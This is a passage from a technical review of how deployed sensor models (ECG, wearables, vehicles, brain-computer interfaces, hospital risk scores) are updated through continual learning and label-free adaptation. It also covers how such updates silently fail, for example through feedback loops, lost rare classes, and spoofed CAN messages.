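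All five errors in the table were measured on the manoeuvre that the network had just trained on, so they show how closely it fitted that recording and may not hold on another wet road. The datasets were also tiny: at 200 readings a second, the dry-road set lasts about four and a half minutes and the wet manoeuvre 12 seconds. Full retraining took 78 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor, so a manufacturer with this little data could just retrain. The time saved by avoiding full retraining would matter only with thousands of hours of driving.

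Hosseinzadeh also built a fallback that I find at least as useful as the update. When incoming data look unfamiliar, the software switches from the network to an estimator based on the physics of the car. This gives the car a usable speed estimate while engineers collect data and decide whether to retrain.

In a much larger vehicle study, *Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a network to forecast where surrounding cars will go next. They used drone recordings of traffic from three countries and trained the network on eight locations in turn: three intersections, three roundabouts and two places where traffic merges. Their method, Dual-LS, keeps two stores of past examples, one picked at random and one chosen for variety, and combines a model that learns quickly with one that changes slowly.

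In the best cases, Dual-LS cut forgetting by 74% and, for the first location, needed 94% less memory than joint training with little effect on the error. The comparison with three other continual-learning methods (A-GEM, DER and one that stores varied examples) is more informative. Dual-LS had lower errors than all three with stores of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, over ten runs each, though joint training remained the most accurate. Larger stores helped Dual-LS and the variety-based method more than they helped A-GEM and DER.

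All the methods, including training without protection against forgetting, did about equally well on the location they had learned last. They differed only when Li and colleagues tested them on earlier locations. Dual-LS would therefore do little for a delivery van that never leaves its district, but it might greatly help a car that drives through several cities in a week.

### How far the best methods trail joint training

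The studies use different scores, so their raw numbers can't be compared directly. The methods can instead be compared by how much of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training each one closes. The table includes one more result from Kiyasseh and colleagues, who also trained on the 12 leads of an ECG (12 electrical views of the same heartbeat) one after another. For activity recognition, the upper bound stands in for joint training.

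| What the model predicts | What changes between tasks | Fine-tuning | Best protected method | Joint training | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm | Time of year | 0.824 | 0.856 (MIR) | 0.971 | 22% |
| Heart rhythm | Institution | 0.589 | 0.664 (CLOPS) | 0.825 | 32% |
| Heart rhythm | ECG lead | 0.687 | 0.731 (CLOPS) | 0.730 | All of it |
| Death in hospital (LSTM) | Season | 67.8% | 67.8% (a variant of EWC) | 65.9% | No gap |
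| Death in hospital (LSTM) | Hospital, 35 in turn | 52.0% | 55.5% (GEM) | 56.9% | 71% |
| Activity (PAMAP2) | Wearer | 56.7% | 90.1% (DER++) | 92.8% | 93% |
| Activity (RealWorld) | Wearer | 51.4% | 77.1% (DER++) | 79.9% | 90% |
| Driver's identity | Driver | 18.2% | 89.0% (DER++) | 99.4% | 87% |

These shares slightly overstate the benefit of continual learning, because each row uses whichever method turned out best. The driver row leaves out SmooDER because averaging would help the other methods too.

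Replay in some form has the best record, and DER++ is the strongest candidate for a first choice. It won the activity tests in a paper written to promote another method. I give that result extra weight because CLOPS, SmooDER, Dual-LS and the gates all did well in tests run by their own inventors, who had reason to tune them carefully. In the traffic study, however, DER, a simpler relative of DER++, lost to Dual-LS.

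Methods that keep no examples did much worse when tasks differed a lot. EWC, one such method, gained almost 10 points on one activity dataset, but nothing with new drivers and almost nothing across 35 hospitals. GEM's results varied widely. It did best across those hospitals and worst across the seasons in the same study, and on the ECGs it either scored close to chance or failed because its optimisation problem had no usable solution.

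None of these studies tested DER++ on a seasonal split. Its successes came from tests where fine-tuning learned each new task well but forgot the earlier ones. A team can check whether its own data behave this way by fine-tuning once and filling in the score table. Replay will probably help if the diagonal is high and the last row is low. If the diagonal is low, the training settings and labels are the first things to check.

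### How few tests follow the calendar

Only two of these seven studies, the ECG and intensive-care ones, sorted their tasks by time of year. The others used new people, drivers, places, road surfaces or clusters of similar signals. Such changes matter, and they are convenient to study because they are large and have clear boundaries, but the results are a poor guide to how a method would handle a sensor that ages by a fraction of a per cent each week.

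Even in the two seasonal studies, no season recurs. When these studies tested an updated model on an earlier season, they used held-out patients from the original data. That test shows whether the model still handles last winter's data, but a deployed model has to handle next winter, when some of the patients, devices and treatments will be different.

None of the tests included permanent drift that made old answers wrong, and the usual scores would be misleading if they had. Suppose a garage replaces a car's sensor and engineers compare two updates to the model that uses its readings. Update A scores 0.88 on readings from the old sensor and 0.80 on readings from the new one, while update B scores 0.60 and 0.90. A has the higher final average (0.84 against 0.75) and better backward transfer, but B is the better model for this car because all future readings will come from the new sensor.

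## Updating when no labels arrive

The update methods described so far all need labels for the new data, which most deployed sensor models rarely get. People don't record every switch from walking to standing, cardiologists read only a fraction of what a wearable records, and mechanics open a gearbox only when something seems wrong. Pavan and colleagues list scarce labels as one of three constraints on learning inside small devices, along with limited memory and computing power and the inability to validate a solution before it is deployed.

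Forecasting models are an exception because the true values arrive one after another once the forecast has been made, so software can learn from them (*Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, 2026). The electric-car models that waited one to three seconds for the true battery power worked this way. A classifier of heart rhythms or bearing faults doesn't automatically receive the true labels.

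Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model using the unlabelled data it is processing. Its methods differ mainly in what they use in place of labels.

### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal v:

output = a × (v − mean) / standard deviation + b

The simplest adaptation replaces the stored mean and standard deviation with values from recent data and changes nothing else. If a sensor offset raises every reading by 5, the mean also rises by 5 and the offset cancels out. In *REFIT*, Tang (2026) added constant offsets to recordings from wearable motion sensors, which cut the accuracy of activity recognition from 0.843 to 0.337. Recomputing the statistics raised it to 0.860.

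This method can also remove real information. Suppose v is 6 when the wearer sits and 14 when they walk, and the training data contain equal amounts of each. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 4, so with a = 1 and b = 0, sitting becomes −1 and walking becomes +1. If the software recomputes the mean over an hour's walk, it gets 14, and walking becomes 0, halfway between the training values for sitting and walking.

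### Minimising entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible classes:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Tent, a widely used method, lowers the average entropy of the predictions on each incoming batch by adjusting only the scale and shift parameters, a and b, in the normalisation layers. This can help when each class still forms its own cluster, because moving the decision boundary into the gap between clusters makes most predictions more certain.

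With two classes, it is easy to see what can go wrong. Let z be a model's score for atrial fibrillation, so that the probability of atrial fibrillation is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and that of a normal rhythm is 1 − p. The slope of the entropy is

dH/dz = −z × p × (1 − p)

Training moves z against this slope, so a positive score rises and a negative score falls. The formula does not use the true rhythm. The last two columns of the table show the ordinary training loss, which is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the true rhythm.

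| Probability of atrial fibrillation | Entropy | Loss if it is atrial fibrillation | Loss if the rhythm is normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The entropy falls by the same amount from the first row to the last whether the first guess was right or wrong. If it was wrong, the loss almost quadruples.

### Pseudo-labels and slow teachers

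A pseudo-label is a model's own output used as if it were the true label. Typically, the software runs the model on new windows and trains it on the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold. If a confident prediction is wrong, training on it makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake. Some methods instead take pseudo-labels from the structure of the data. *Pre-training, personalization, and self-calibration* does this for a decoder of muscle signals by clustering new recordings, assuming that the signals change slowly.

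A slowly moving teacher reduces the damage from a few bad batches. The software keeps two copies of the model, trains one of them (the student) on the other's outputs, and after each step updates the teacher:

teacher weights = m × old teacher weights + (1 − m) × student weights

With m = 0.999, one bad step moves the teacher's weights only a thousandth of the way toward the student's. But if the student settles on wrong weights, the teacher covers half the distance to them in 693 steps, which is less than two hours at one step per ten-second window.

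### Tests on brain and movement signals

Most of these methods come from image recognition, and they have performed poorly on sensor data. In *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models*, Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun (2026) tested three of them on electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity, using four large pretrained models and five datasets. The tasks included detecting seizures and classifying sleep stages. Two of the methods, Tent and SHOT, train by gradient steps, and SHOT combines entropy minimisation with pseudo-labels. Both often did worse than no adaptation.

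The third method, T3A, does not change the network's weights. It averages the internal features of inputs that the model assigned to each class with low entropy, then classifies new inputs by their similarity to those averages. On sleep staging from electrodes in the ear, which was not part of any model's pretraining, T3A raised balanced accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points on average over the four models, while Tent lowered it by 2.9 points and SHOT by 3.8. T3A's largest average gain was 18.9 points, for one model on seizure data, but all three methods reduced performance on a dataset of normal and abnormal EEGs. Lee and colleagues did not test drift over time.

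The time order of the data is a further difficulty. Zhou, Xie and Jie (2026), in *Temporal Structure Matters for Efficient Test-Time Adaptation in Wearable Human Activity Recognition*, trained models on one person and tested them on another, using recordings of everyday life. They kept the windows in their original order, whereas conventional tests shuffle them. The table gives the average F1 score over six pairs of people in each dataset. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found, and here it weights every activity equally.

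| Method | HARTH | CAPTURE-24 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.9% | 41.4% |
| Tent | 68.5% | 41.3% |
| SAR (entropy, skipping unreliable samples) | 60.1% | 28.8% |
| NOTE (designed for correlated streams) | 55.7% | 37.8% |
| RoTTA (with a memory bank) | 67.0% | 40.9% |
| ACCUP (clustering with pseudo-labels) | 23.7% | 18.4% |
| OATTA (uses the order of activities) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| SIGHT (the paper's own method) | 76.7% | 48.8% |

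ACCUP's collapse is striking because it was designed for time series. *Augmented Contrastive Clustering with Uncertainty-Aware Prototyping for Time Series Test Time Adaptation* (2025) introduced it and tested it on activities, machine faults and sleep stages. In a later study of contaminated streams, it averaged 83.9% on a different activity dataset, recorded from scripted movements. Time order is a likely reason for the difference, but the datasets and training also differ.

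The two methods that helped most rely on people usually continuing what they are doing. SIGHT multiplies the network's probabilities by a second set, then rescales the results to add up to 1. While the signal looks as expected, the second set is the previous refined prediction. Suppose that prediction was 0.9 for walking and 0.1 for sitting, and the network now gives 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.36 and 0.06, so walking stays ahead with 86%. When the signal departs sharply from what walking should look like, SIGHT relies instead on which activity the change suggests. Like the averaging that helped with driver identification, this corrects isolated mistakes without retraining the network.

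*Beyond Clean Data* (Wang, Wang and Gao, 2026) filled half of each adaptation batch with unsuitable data, such as random noise or recordings from another dataset, and scored the models on clean data. RoTTA's F1 on machine faults ranged from 37.5% to 91.1% depending on the contamination, while SoTTA, a method designed for noisy streams, stayed between 81.1% and 81.2%. SoTTA may have been stable because it changed the model very little, but the comparison doesn't include an unadapted model to test this.

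### REFIT: correcting a known physical change

REFIT takes a narrower approach. When someone moves a watch to the other wrist or puts a strap sensor back on turned, the person moves as before but the motion appears on different sensor axes. Tang's software looks for the rotation or reflection that undoes this, in three steps:

1. Recognise the change. The software fits six kinds of change, including rotations, reflections and offsets, to half of the wearer's windows and measures how much mismatch with the training data each one removes from the other half. If the data already lie within the range of the training users, it changes nothing.
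2. Correct the readings before they reach the model, then recompute the normalisation statistics.
3. Estimate the corrected model's accuracy from its confidence. If the estimate is too low, ask the wearer to put the sensor back in place.

A box-shaped sensor on a strap can sit in 24 orientations. Gravity dominates the average acceleration, so if the average has shifted from one axis to another, only four orientations are consistent with the shift. The correct one of those four can then be identified from how the axes vary together.

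In a test where people reattached three of their nine sensors themselves, the unadapted model had an accuracy of 0.547 on new people. Recomputing the statistics raised it to 0.808, SHOT to 0.827 and REFIT to 0.955. For sensors on the opposite side of the body, REFIT reached 0.705 and SHOT 0.503. The other methods have no direct way to rotate a sensor's axes back to their original orientation, so REFIT's lead reflects the value of knowing what has changed more than how well label-free learning works in general.

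REFIT recovered only 1.4% of cases in which the sensor had moved to a different part of the body, so the final check matters. In an exploratory analysis, the check kept 85% of the successful corrections and rejected 95% of the failed ones. The same rule, applied before the correction, kept only half of the cases that REFIT could repair.

### Recalibrating brain-computer interfaces

The strongest evidence for pseudo-labels comes from people with paralysis who write or move a cursor using electrodes implanted in the brain. The signals change within days as the electrodes shift and neurons behave differently, so users often have to stop and copy prompted examples to recalibrate the decoder.

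Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, avoided these interruptions for a man who wrote by imagining handwriting. After each sentence, a language model corrected the decoded text, and the software trained the decoder on this corrected text, called a pseudo-label, mixed with stored examples. Over 403 days of roughly monthly sessions, the decoder got 6.2% of words wrong with recalibration and 26.5% without it. When the researchers replayed recorded sessions with better settings, training on pseudo-labels gave an error of 3.7%, compared with 2.1% for training on the true sentences.

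Without the language model, the decoder's character error after recalibration was 19.2% instead of 4.8%. The language model's statistics of English do not depend on the drifting brain signals, so it can correct mistakes that the decoder would otherwise be trained on. A bearing monitor has no comparable source of corrections unless engineers add one, such as a physical model of the machine.

*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for cursor control that infers which target the user was aiming for from the cursor's path, then retrains the decoder, giving more weight to the targets it can infer with confidence. In simulations, realigning each day's signals to match the previous day's let small errors add up, and more data did not remove them. Target inference did remove accumulated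 errors. After 60 simulated days, reaching a target took 1.50 seconds on average, about the same as the 1.54 seconds with true labels. Target inference also outperformed alignment during a month of real use by one participant.

Wilson and colleagues attribute this self-correction to the user, who watches the cursor and steers against its errors. The wearer of a heart monitor cannot do that, because they don't know which rhythm classification was wrong. These results therefore provide little evidence about monitors whose users cannot check the output.

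*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech interface that recalibrated itself in the background while a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis used it at home for more than 3,800 hours. He rated every sentence and could correct it. According to the review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), the system's updates use sentences he had confirmed as correct. These sentences are true labels that take little extra effort to collect. The decoder got 53.3% of his sentences completely right, and he corrected another 12.9%. A wearable could similarly show the prompt "Were you cycling?", though its user could not confirm an irregular heartbeat.

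### Learning on the device

Wearables and small controllers further restrict the choice of update method. The survey by Pavan and colleagues covers chips that run below 500 MHz and draw less than half a watt. Working memory is usually the main limit, because it has to hold the model's parameters, the input, stored examples and the intermediate results of training at once. Methods without gradient steps avoid much of this memory use. In Tang's timing tests, REFIT took at most 3 seconds, compared with 26 to 88 seconds for SHOT.

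The survey also describes a "single-change regime", in which the data change once, at deployment, and then stay stable. A wearable could treat each new wearer as a single change, adapting over the first few days and then freezing the model. That limits how long errors can build up, but the frozen model can't adapt to later changes, such as those the following winter. Pavan and colleagues find a persistent gap between the benchmarks used to test on-device methods and the conditions in which devices operate.

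Some sensors can be corrected without labels because physics gives the true value in certain situations. For example, suppose heat makes a motionless gyroscope report a rotation of 0.5 degrees per second. After a minute, the estimated direction is wrong by 30 degrees. When the accelerometer indicates that the device is lying still, the software can assume the true rotation is zero, store the false reading for that temperature, and subtract it later. The main risk is that the software mistakes a slow, steady turn for rest. The update changes one number per temperature, which an engineer can easily inspect.

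### Collapse to a few classes

As a model keeps adapting over a long period, errors can accumulate until it predicts only a few classes for all inputs. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) calls this model collapse. Entropy minimisation favours collapse because a model that always predicts "normal rhythm" with full confidence has zero entropy. If 2% of windows show atrial fibrillation and the rest are normal, this model is 98% accurate but misses every case of atrial fibrillation.

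SHOT counters collapse with a term that rewards varied predictions:

diversity term = Σ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ

Here p̄ₖ is the average probability of class k over all the data, and training minimizes the term. With two classes, the term is 0 after a complete collapse and −0.69 when the model predicts each class half the time. But a model that correctly finds atrial fibrillation in 2% of the data scores only −0.10, so minimizing the term pushes it towards false alarms. Sensor data are usually unbalanced in this way because faults and dangerous rhythms are rare.

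Resetting the model to the deployed version erases the accumulated errors. Lim and colleagues object that resets on a fixed schedule happen regardless of the risk of collapse, and that full resets discard useful knowledge. Their method determines when to reset and which parts of the model to restore, and includes a step to recover essential knowledge lost in the reset. They report improvements on long-term benchmarks, but the sensor studies above did not compare reset strategies.

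A reset also works only if the deployed version still fits current data well enough to adapt again. In Wilson and colleagues' simulation, users needed 7.9 seconds per target when target inference started from the original decoder after 60 days, compared with 1.5 seconds when it had updated the decoder daily. Under permanent drift, engineers therefore need to periodically replace the reset point with a newer version tested on labelled data.

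### Correlated data and untested settings

Neighbouring sensor windows are usually alike, so a batch may contain only one activity, as in the hour's walk. Longer batches don't necessarily solve this. On one dataset, REFIT reached an accuracy of 0.851 with 256 windows drawn at random from a recording, but only 0.501 with 256 consecutive windows, which covered about 21 minutes. Tang recommends collecting windows over the day's activities before running the correction. A system in a car could likewise collect data from both town and motorway driving first. This delay is acceptable for a turned sensor but may be too long for a sudden fault.

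Every method also has settings, such as a learning rate or confidence threshold, that engineers would normally choose by comparing accuracy on labelled data. Fan and colleagues had no validation set for future signals, so they tested settings on past recordings. Training until the loss was very low made the decoder fit wrong pseudo-labels, while a high learning rate could make training unstable. Tang set the thresholds for recognising shifts on one dataset and ran the main tests of that step on other data. For a seasonal system, engineers can similarly choose settings by replaying last year's labelled recordings in time order, then test those settings on different wearers or vehicles.

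### Changing less and skipping doubtful samples

Updating fewer parameters limits how much a model can change, but which ones are updated matters more than how many. Tent changes only the scale and offset values in normalisation layers, yet it harmed most of the EEG models. In the handwriting study, updating only the decoder's input layer gave a character error of 7.0%, not far above the 4.8% from updating the whole decoder. That layer suited the problem because much of the drift resembled a gradual rotation of the brain signals.

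Skipping or down-weighting doubtful samples has mixed support too. SAR skips them but still lost 7 to 13 points on the time-ordered activity data. Wang and colleagues weight each sample by its entropy and don't use pseudo-labels to decide which samples belong together. Adding this method to ACCUP raised its average F1 under contamination from 80.3% to 93.0% on machine faults, but only from 83.9% to 84.8% on activities. With two classes and no other rescaling, a prediction made with 99% confidence gets about seven times the weight of one made with 70%, even if the confident prediction is wrong.

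### Monitoring risk during adaptation

Tang also cites risk monitoring, a 2025 method by Schirmer and colleagues that gives a warning if a model starts to perform worse as it adapts. Resets and sample selection give no such warning, so both can run for months without anyone knowing whether the adapted model is still better than the deployed version.

It is difficult to find a measure of risk that adaptation does not distort. Label-free accuracy estimates often rely on confidence, which entropy minimisation raises directly. If the estimate counts predictions above 70% confidence as correct, raising a wrong prediction from 65% to 75% increases the estimated accuracy even though the prediction is still wrong. REFIT is less prone to this problem because it takes no gradient steps towards higher confidence.

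Without labels, a monitor can still check for changes in the signals. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* describes a label-free measure of change in brain signals that correlated with how well two people controlled a cursor (0.93 and 0.72). Their decoders stayed fixed, so the correlation might weaken once a decoder adapts. For a heart or engine monitor, a small random sample of true labels is a safer check. Comparing the adapted model with a frozen copy of the deployed version on that sample also shows whether adaptation has helped.

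## How an adapting model goes wrong without an alarm

An adapting model can get worse unnoticed for several reasons besides missing labels. It can learn to treat a slowly developing fault as normal, train on outcomes that its own alarms have changed, lose the ability to recognize a rare condition while its average score improves, or adapt to data that someone supplied to corrupt it. In each case, routine metrics may stay steady or even improve. Freezing the model doesn't remove the problem, because frozen models also make errors that go unnoticed.

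### A slow fault learned as normal

Many monitors compare each reading with a baseline that follows recent data. Suppose the software moves the baseline a fraction a of the way towards each new daily reading, and raises an alarm when the residual (reading minus baseline) exceeds 5 °C. If a fault makes a part r degrees warmer each day, then

tomorrow's residual = (1 − a) × today's residual + r

The residual grows until the baseline rises as fast as the part's temperature, which happens when the residual reaches r/a. With r = 0.1 °C per day and a = 0.05, the residual never exceeds 2 °C. After 200 days the part is 20 °C hotter, the baseline has risen by 18 °C, and no alarm has sounded.

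| Fraction a | Upper limit of the residual | Alarm at 5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed baseline) | None | Day 50 |
| 0.01 | 10 °C | Day 69 |
| 0.02 | 5 °C | Never |
| 0.05 | 2 °C | Never |

A slower baseline catches this fault but also reacts to the seasons. If the air around the machine is 15 °C warmer in summer than in winter, a baseline with a = 0.01 produces a seasonal residual of about 6.5 °C and a false alarm every year. Raising a to 0.02 barely prevents the false alarm and hides the fault. A chart of prediction errors won't help, because the errors stay small throughout.

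Tveten and Stakkeland describe masking a real fault as the worst case for a monitor that adapts. Their corrections for ship motors therefore ignore the latest readings, with a lag that should be longer than any overheating event. On data without drift, their continuously adapting version missed 57 of 1,000 simulated faults, while a version that did not adapt missed 66, so the safeguard seems to have worked. But the simulated faults heated the motor by 0.62 °C a minute, which takes it from 80 °C to failure at 145 °C in under two hours. The tests did not include a fault that develops over months, which would be no faster than ordinary drift.

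Software that monitors industrial processes has the same difficulty. *Continual learning-based probabilistic slow feature analysis for multimode dynamic process monitoring* (2022) describes a monitor that updates itself when a new operating mode appears and raises an alarm when a fault occurs. Some patterns in the monitor's statistics can come from either a sudden fault or normal drift, and according to the paper, telling them apart requires further data and prior knowledge.

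Two simple checks would reveal the slow fault, provided the software first corrects the readings for outdoor temperature. One is an alarm that sounds when the baseline has moved a total of 5 °C since the last inspection, which would happen on day 70. The other is the average residual, which should be close to zero for a healthy part but here stays near +2 °C for months. If daily readings have independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 °C, the average of 30 residuals has a standard error of about 0.55 °C, so a lasting 2 °C offset is easy to detect. *Learning, fast and slow* (2025) uses a related check, which records the model's errors on reference data and treats later errors outside the expected range as a sign of abnormal behaviour.

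### Alarms that change the labels

When an alarm leads to successful treatment, the model's prediction can look wrong. Suppose 100 hospital patients have the same pattern of readings, and 80 of them would deteriorate without extra care. The model flags all 100, and treatment prevents deterioration in 50 of the 80. The records then show only 30 patients deteriorating, so retraining on those records lowers the model's risk estimate for the pattern from 80% to 30%. If the alarm threshold is 40%, the next 100 patients with this pattern get no alarm, and up to 80 of them deteriorate.

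This can happen with vehicles too. If a mechanic replaces a worn bearing after an alarm, the bearing never fails, and the log may record the alarm as false. A battery forecast can also change its own label if a controller reduces the load in response. The usual metrics don't reveal the problem because they compare predictions with the same altered records, which the retrained model may match well.

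Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this feedback with intensive-care records. They divided the data into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and simulated its use in the next. They relabelled a chosen share of the correctly predicted deaths as survivals, as if treatment had worked. Then they retrained the model and repeated the process, always setting the alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

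When only 5% of correctly predicted deaths were prevented, one retraining lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. The published version of the study, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), reports a 9% to 39% loss of specificity after one retraining.

The loss at 5% is surprisingly large for so few changed labels. The simulation also relabeled as deaths 1% of the patients the model had correctly called safe, on the assumption that doctors would neglect some of them. If one patient in ten dies, this adds about 4 wrong labels per 1,000 patients, roughly as many as the prevented deaths add. These wrong labels fall on the patients who look healthiest, which especially damages a model's ranking. The changed labels also appear to have stayed in the test data, so part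 of the drop may come from scoring against wrong labels.

A study of a model in real use suggests a smaller effect. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, examined CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to choose realistic settings for a simulation. In the setting closest to actual use, 10% of alerts prevented deterioration. Each retraining lowered AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up.

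A hospital's model can also damage the training data for a later model by changing the outcomes used as labels. Vaid and colleagues simulated a kidney-injury model whose alerts prevented some injuries and the deaths that would have followed. When they assumed that half of the correctly predicted injuries were preventable, the labels changed for 185 of the 1,074 deaths in the data for a later mortality model, and that model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

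### False alarms that come true

Feedback can also push predictions in the opposite direction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, but the hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient dies without the treatment, and after more such cases the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. A garage creates similar feedback if it replaces every flagged bearing and records it as worn without inspecting it.

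Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of loop by recording a death wherever a model had falsely predicted one. The model's false-positive rate started at 20% and kept rising over repeated updates. AUROC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in much the same order, so a team monitoring only AUROC would have missed the problem.

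Updating on only the latest data caused the fastest rise, and including the original training data slowed it. Retraining on just the past year, which can work well after a hospital changes its record system, was among the worst choices here. These results assume that clinicians always follow the model, and the effect was much smaller when the simulated clinicians were more sceptical. In a later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), the same team warns that a model may eventually predict its own past outputs instead of the patients' true outcomes.

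Hardt (2026) argues in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can settle down if some part of the target does not depend on the model, even when the model's influence is much larger than that part's. A stable model can still be wrong about individual patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines models that cause harm with no loss of measured performance. It finds that a drop in a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may even indicate that using the model has helped.

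### Recovering the outcome without the alarm

To check for label feedback, a team has to estimate what would have happened without the alarm. It first needs a record of who received an alarm and how staff responded. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends that health systems track everyone affected by a prediction, because nobody can reliably tell later which outcomes were altered.

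Deleting the affected records is an imperfect remedy. Colacci and colleagues removed patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, and report that this may help. In the example of 100 flagged patients, this method would leave only the 30 who deteriorated, so the apparent risk would rise to 100%, although the true risk is 80%. Including older records or unflagged patients could reduce this bias, but a model trained mainly on recent alerts would probably raise too many alarms. Vaid and colleagues tried removing every patient whose prediction led to action and, separately, adding an input that marked those patients. Neither method restored the lost specificity in the retraining test.

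Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, correct the evaluation instead. They estimate how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and add them back:

true share of correct alarms = observed share + prevented outcomes / number of alarms

For the 100 flagged patients, this gives 30% + 50/100 = 80%. In the simulations, an unchanged model appeared to lose about 40% of its sensitivity and 65% of its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) when the probability of treatment rose by 0.16. The correction recovered values close to the true ones.

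This method depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated people can make a useful drug look harmful. The method also assumes one yes-or-no prediction per patient, which does not fit a wearable that makes a new prediction every few seconds.

Randomly withholding some alerts gives cleaner data. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains that scoring the model only on untreated patients uses a biased sample, because staff rarely choose whom to treat at random. The control group of a randomised trial avoids this bias. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating needs current data from care without the model. But Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding alerts may put patients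 at risk once the tool is part of standard care. Withholding an alarm about a deadly heart rhythm would be hard to justify.

The problem is easier to solve for machines, because a mechanic can remove a bearing and measure its wear. That measurement provides a true label even though the repair prevented the failure. The garage should also inspect a few bearings that the model didn't flag, because any faults it missed will be among them.

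### Rare conditions lost behind a better average

An update can improve a model's average performance while making it worse on the cases that matter most. For example, a heart monitor might process 100,000 windows, of which 200 contain ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Tachycardia windows detected, out of 200 | 180 | 60 |
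| Other windows classified correctly, out of 99,800 | 94,810 | 95,808 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 95.9% |

The update improved performance on ordinary windows by 1 percentage point, which outweighs a 60-point loss on tachycardia in the overall figure. If q is the share of rare cases, then

change in accuracy = (1 − q) × gain on common cases − q × loss on rare cases

With q = 0.002, a 60-point loss lowers overall accuracy by only 0.12 points, which almost any improvement on common rhythms can hide. Balanced accuracy would fall from 92.5% to 63% if the model had only these two classes. With ten classes, the same loss would lower it by only 6 points, and improvements on other classes could hide part of that.

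New data and small random replay stores usually contain too few examples of a rare condition to keep a model from forgetting it. Seasonal conditions can also be missing from the test data. Suppose a manufacturer updates a car's road-grip model in July and tests it on July recordings. The update may have ruined the model's performance on ice, but no score calculated from those recordings can reveal this, however the team weights the classes. The team might not discover the problem until cars drive on icy roads in December.

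*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) warns that sudden forgetting in an adaptive medical model could endanger patients, but it supports this with an ethical argument rather than measurements. Direct evidence from deployed sensor models is scarce. Continual-learning studies usually report averages over tasks, which don't show whether a model has stopped recognizing one rare heart rhythm.

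A team can check for this by keeping a permanent set of rare cases and counting how many the model detects before and after each update. The set has to be large enough, and its cases should come from different people or drives so that they are independent. If a model detects all of 59 independent cases, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such cases. A random sample would need about 29,500 windows to include 59 of a condition that appears in one window in 500, so collecting the cases deliberately takes far less work. Comparing each version only with the previous one is risky because small losses can add up over many updates.

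### Misleading data and voltage fingerprints in cars

In data poisoning, an attacker supplies a model with misleading training data so that it learns what the attacker wants. A model that updates itself in service is especially vulnerable, because anyone who can influence its inputs may be able to influence its future behaviour. Small changes spread over many updates can resemble ordinary drift.

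Cars are a well-studied example. Their electronic control units, small computers that manage functions such as braking and steering, commonly exchange messages over a shared network called CAN. Each message carries an identifier but no proof of who sent it, so an intruder who takes over one unit can send messages that appear to come from another.

Each unit produces slightly different voltages because of variations in its components and its position on the wire. Software can use these differences as a fingerprint to identify the sender. The fingerprint changes with temperature, ageing and repairs, so the software has to adapt to those changes without adapting to an intruder's signal.

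Kneib, Schell and Huth (2019), in *On the Robustness of Signal Characteristic-Based Sender Identification*, measured the effect of drift in a Fiat 500 with six control units on the network. They recorded messages in summer, at up to 36 °C, and again 19 weeks later in winter, at down to 0 °C. In between, a garage replaced the battery and radiator fan, which seems to have caused most of the largest voltage change, 3.69%. To simulate attacks, they altered the identifiers of 5% of the messages so that each appeared to come from the wrong unit.

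| Model | Correct sender identified | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on 200 messages per unit | 91.23% | 76.83% |
| Updated when confidence fell | 99.98% | 99.74% |

The fixed model deteriorated with little outward sign. Its software reports an attack only if the model gives the authorised unit a probability below 20% and another unit a probability above 80%. As the fingerprints went out of date, the model became less certain, so fewer attacks met the 80% threshold. The same rule kept false alarms rare, so a driver or engineer would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

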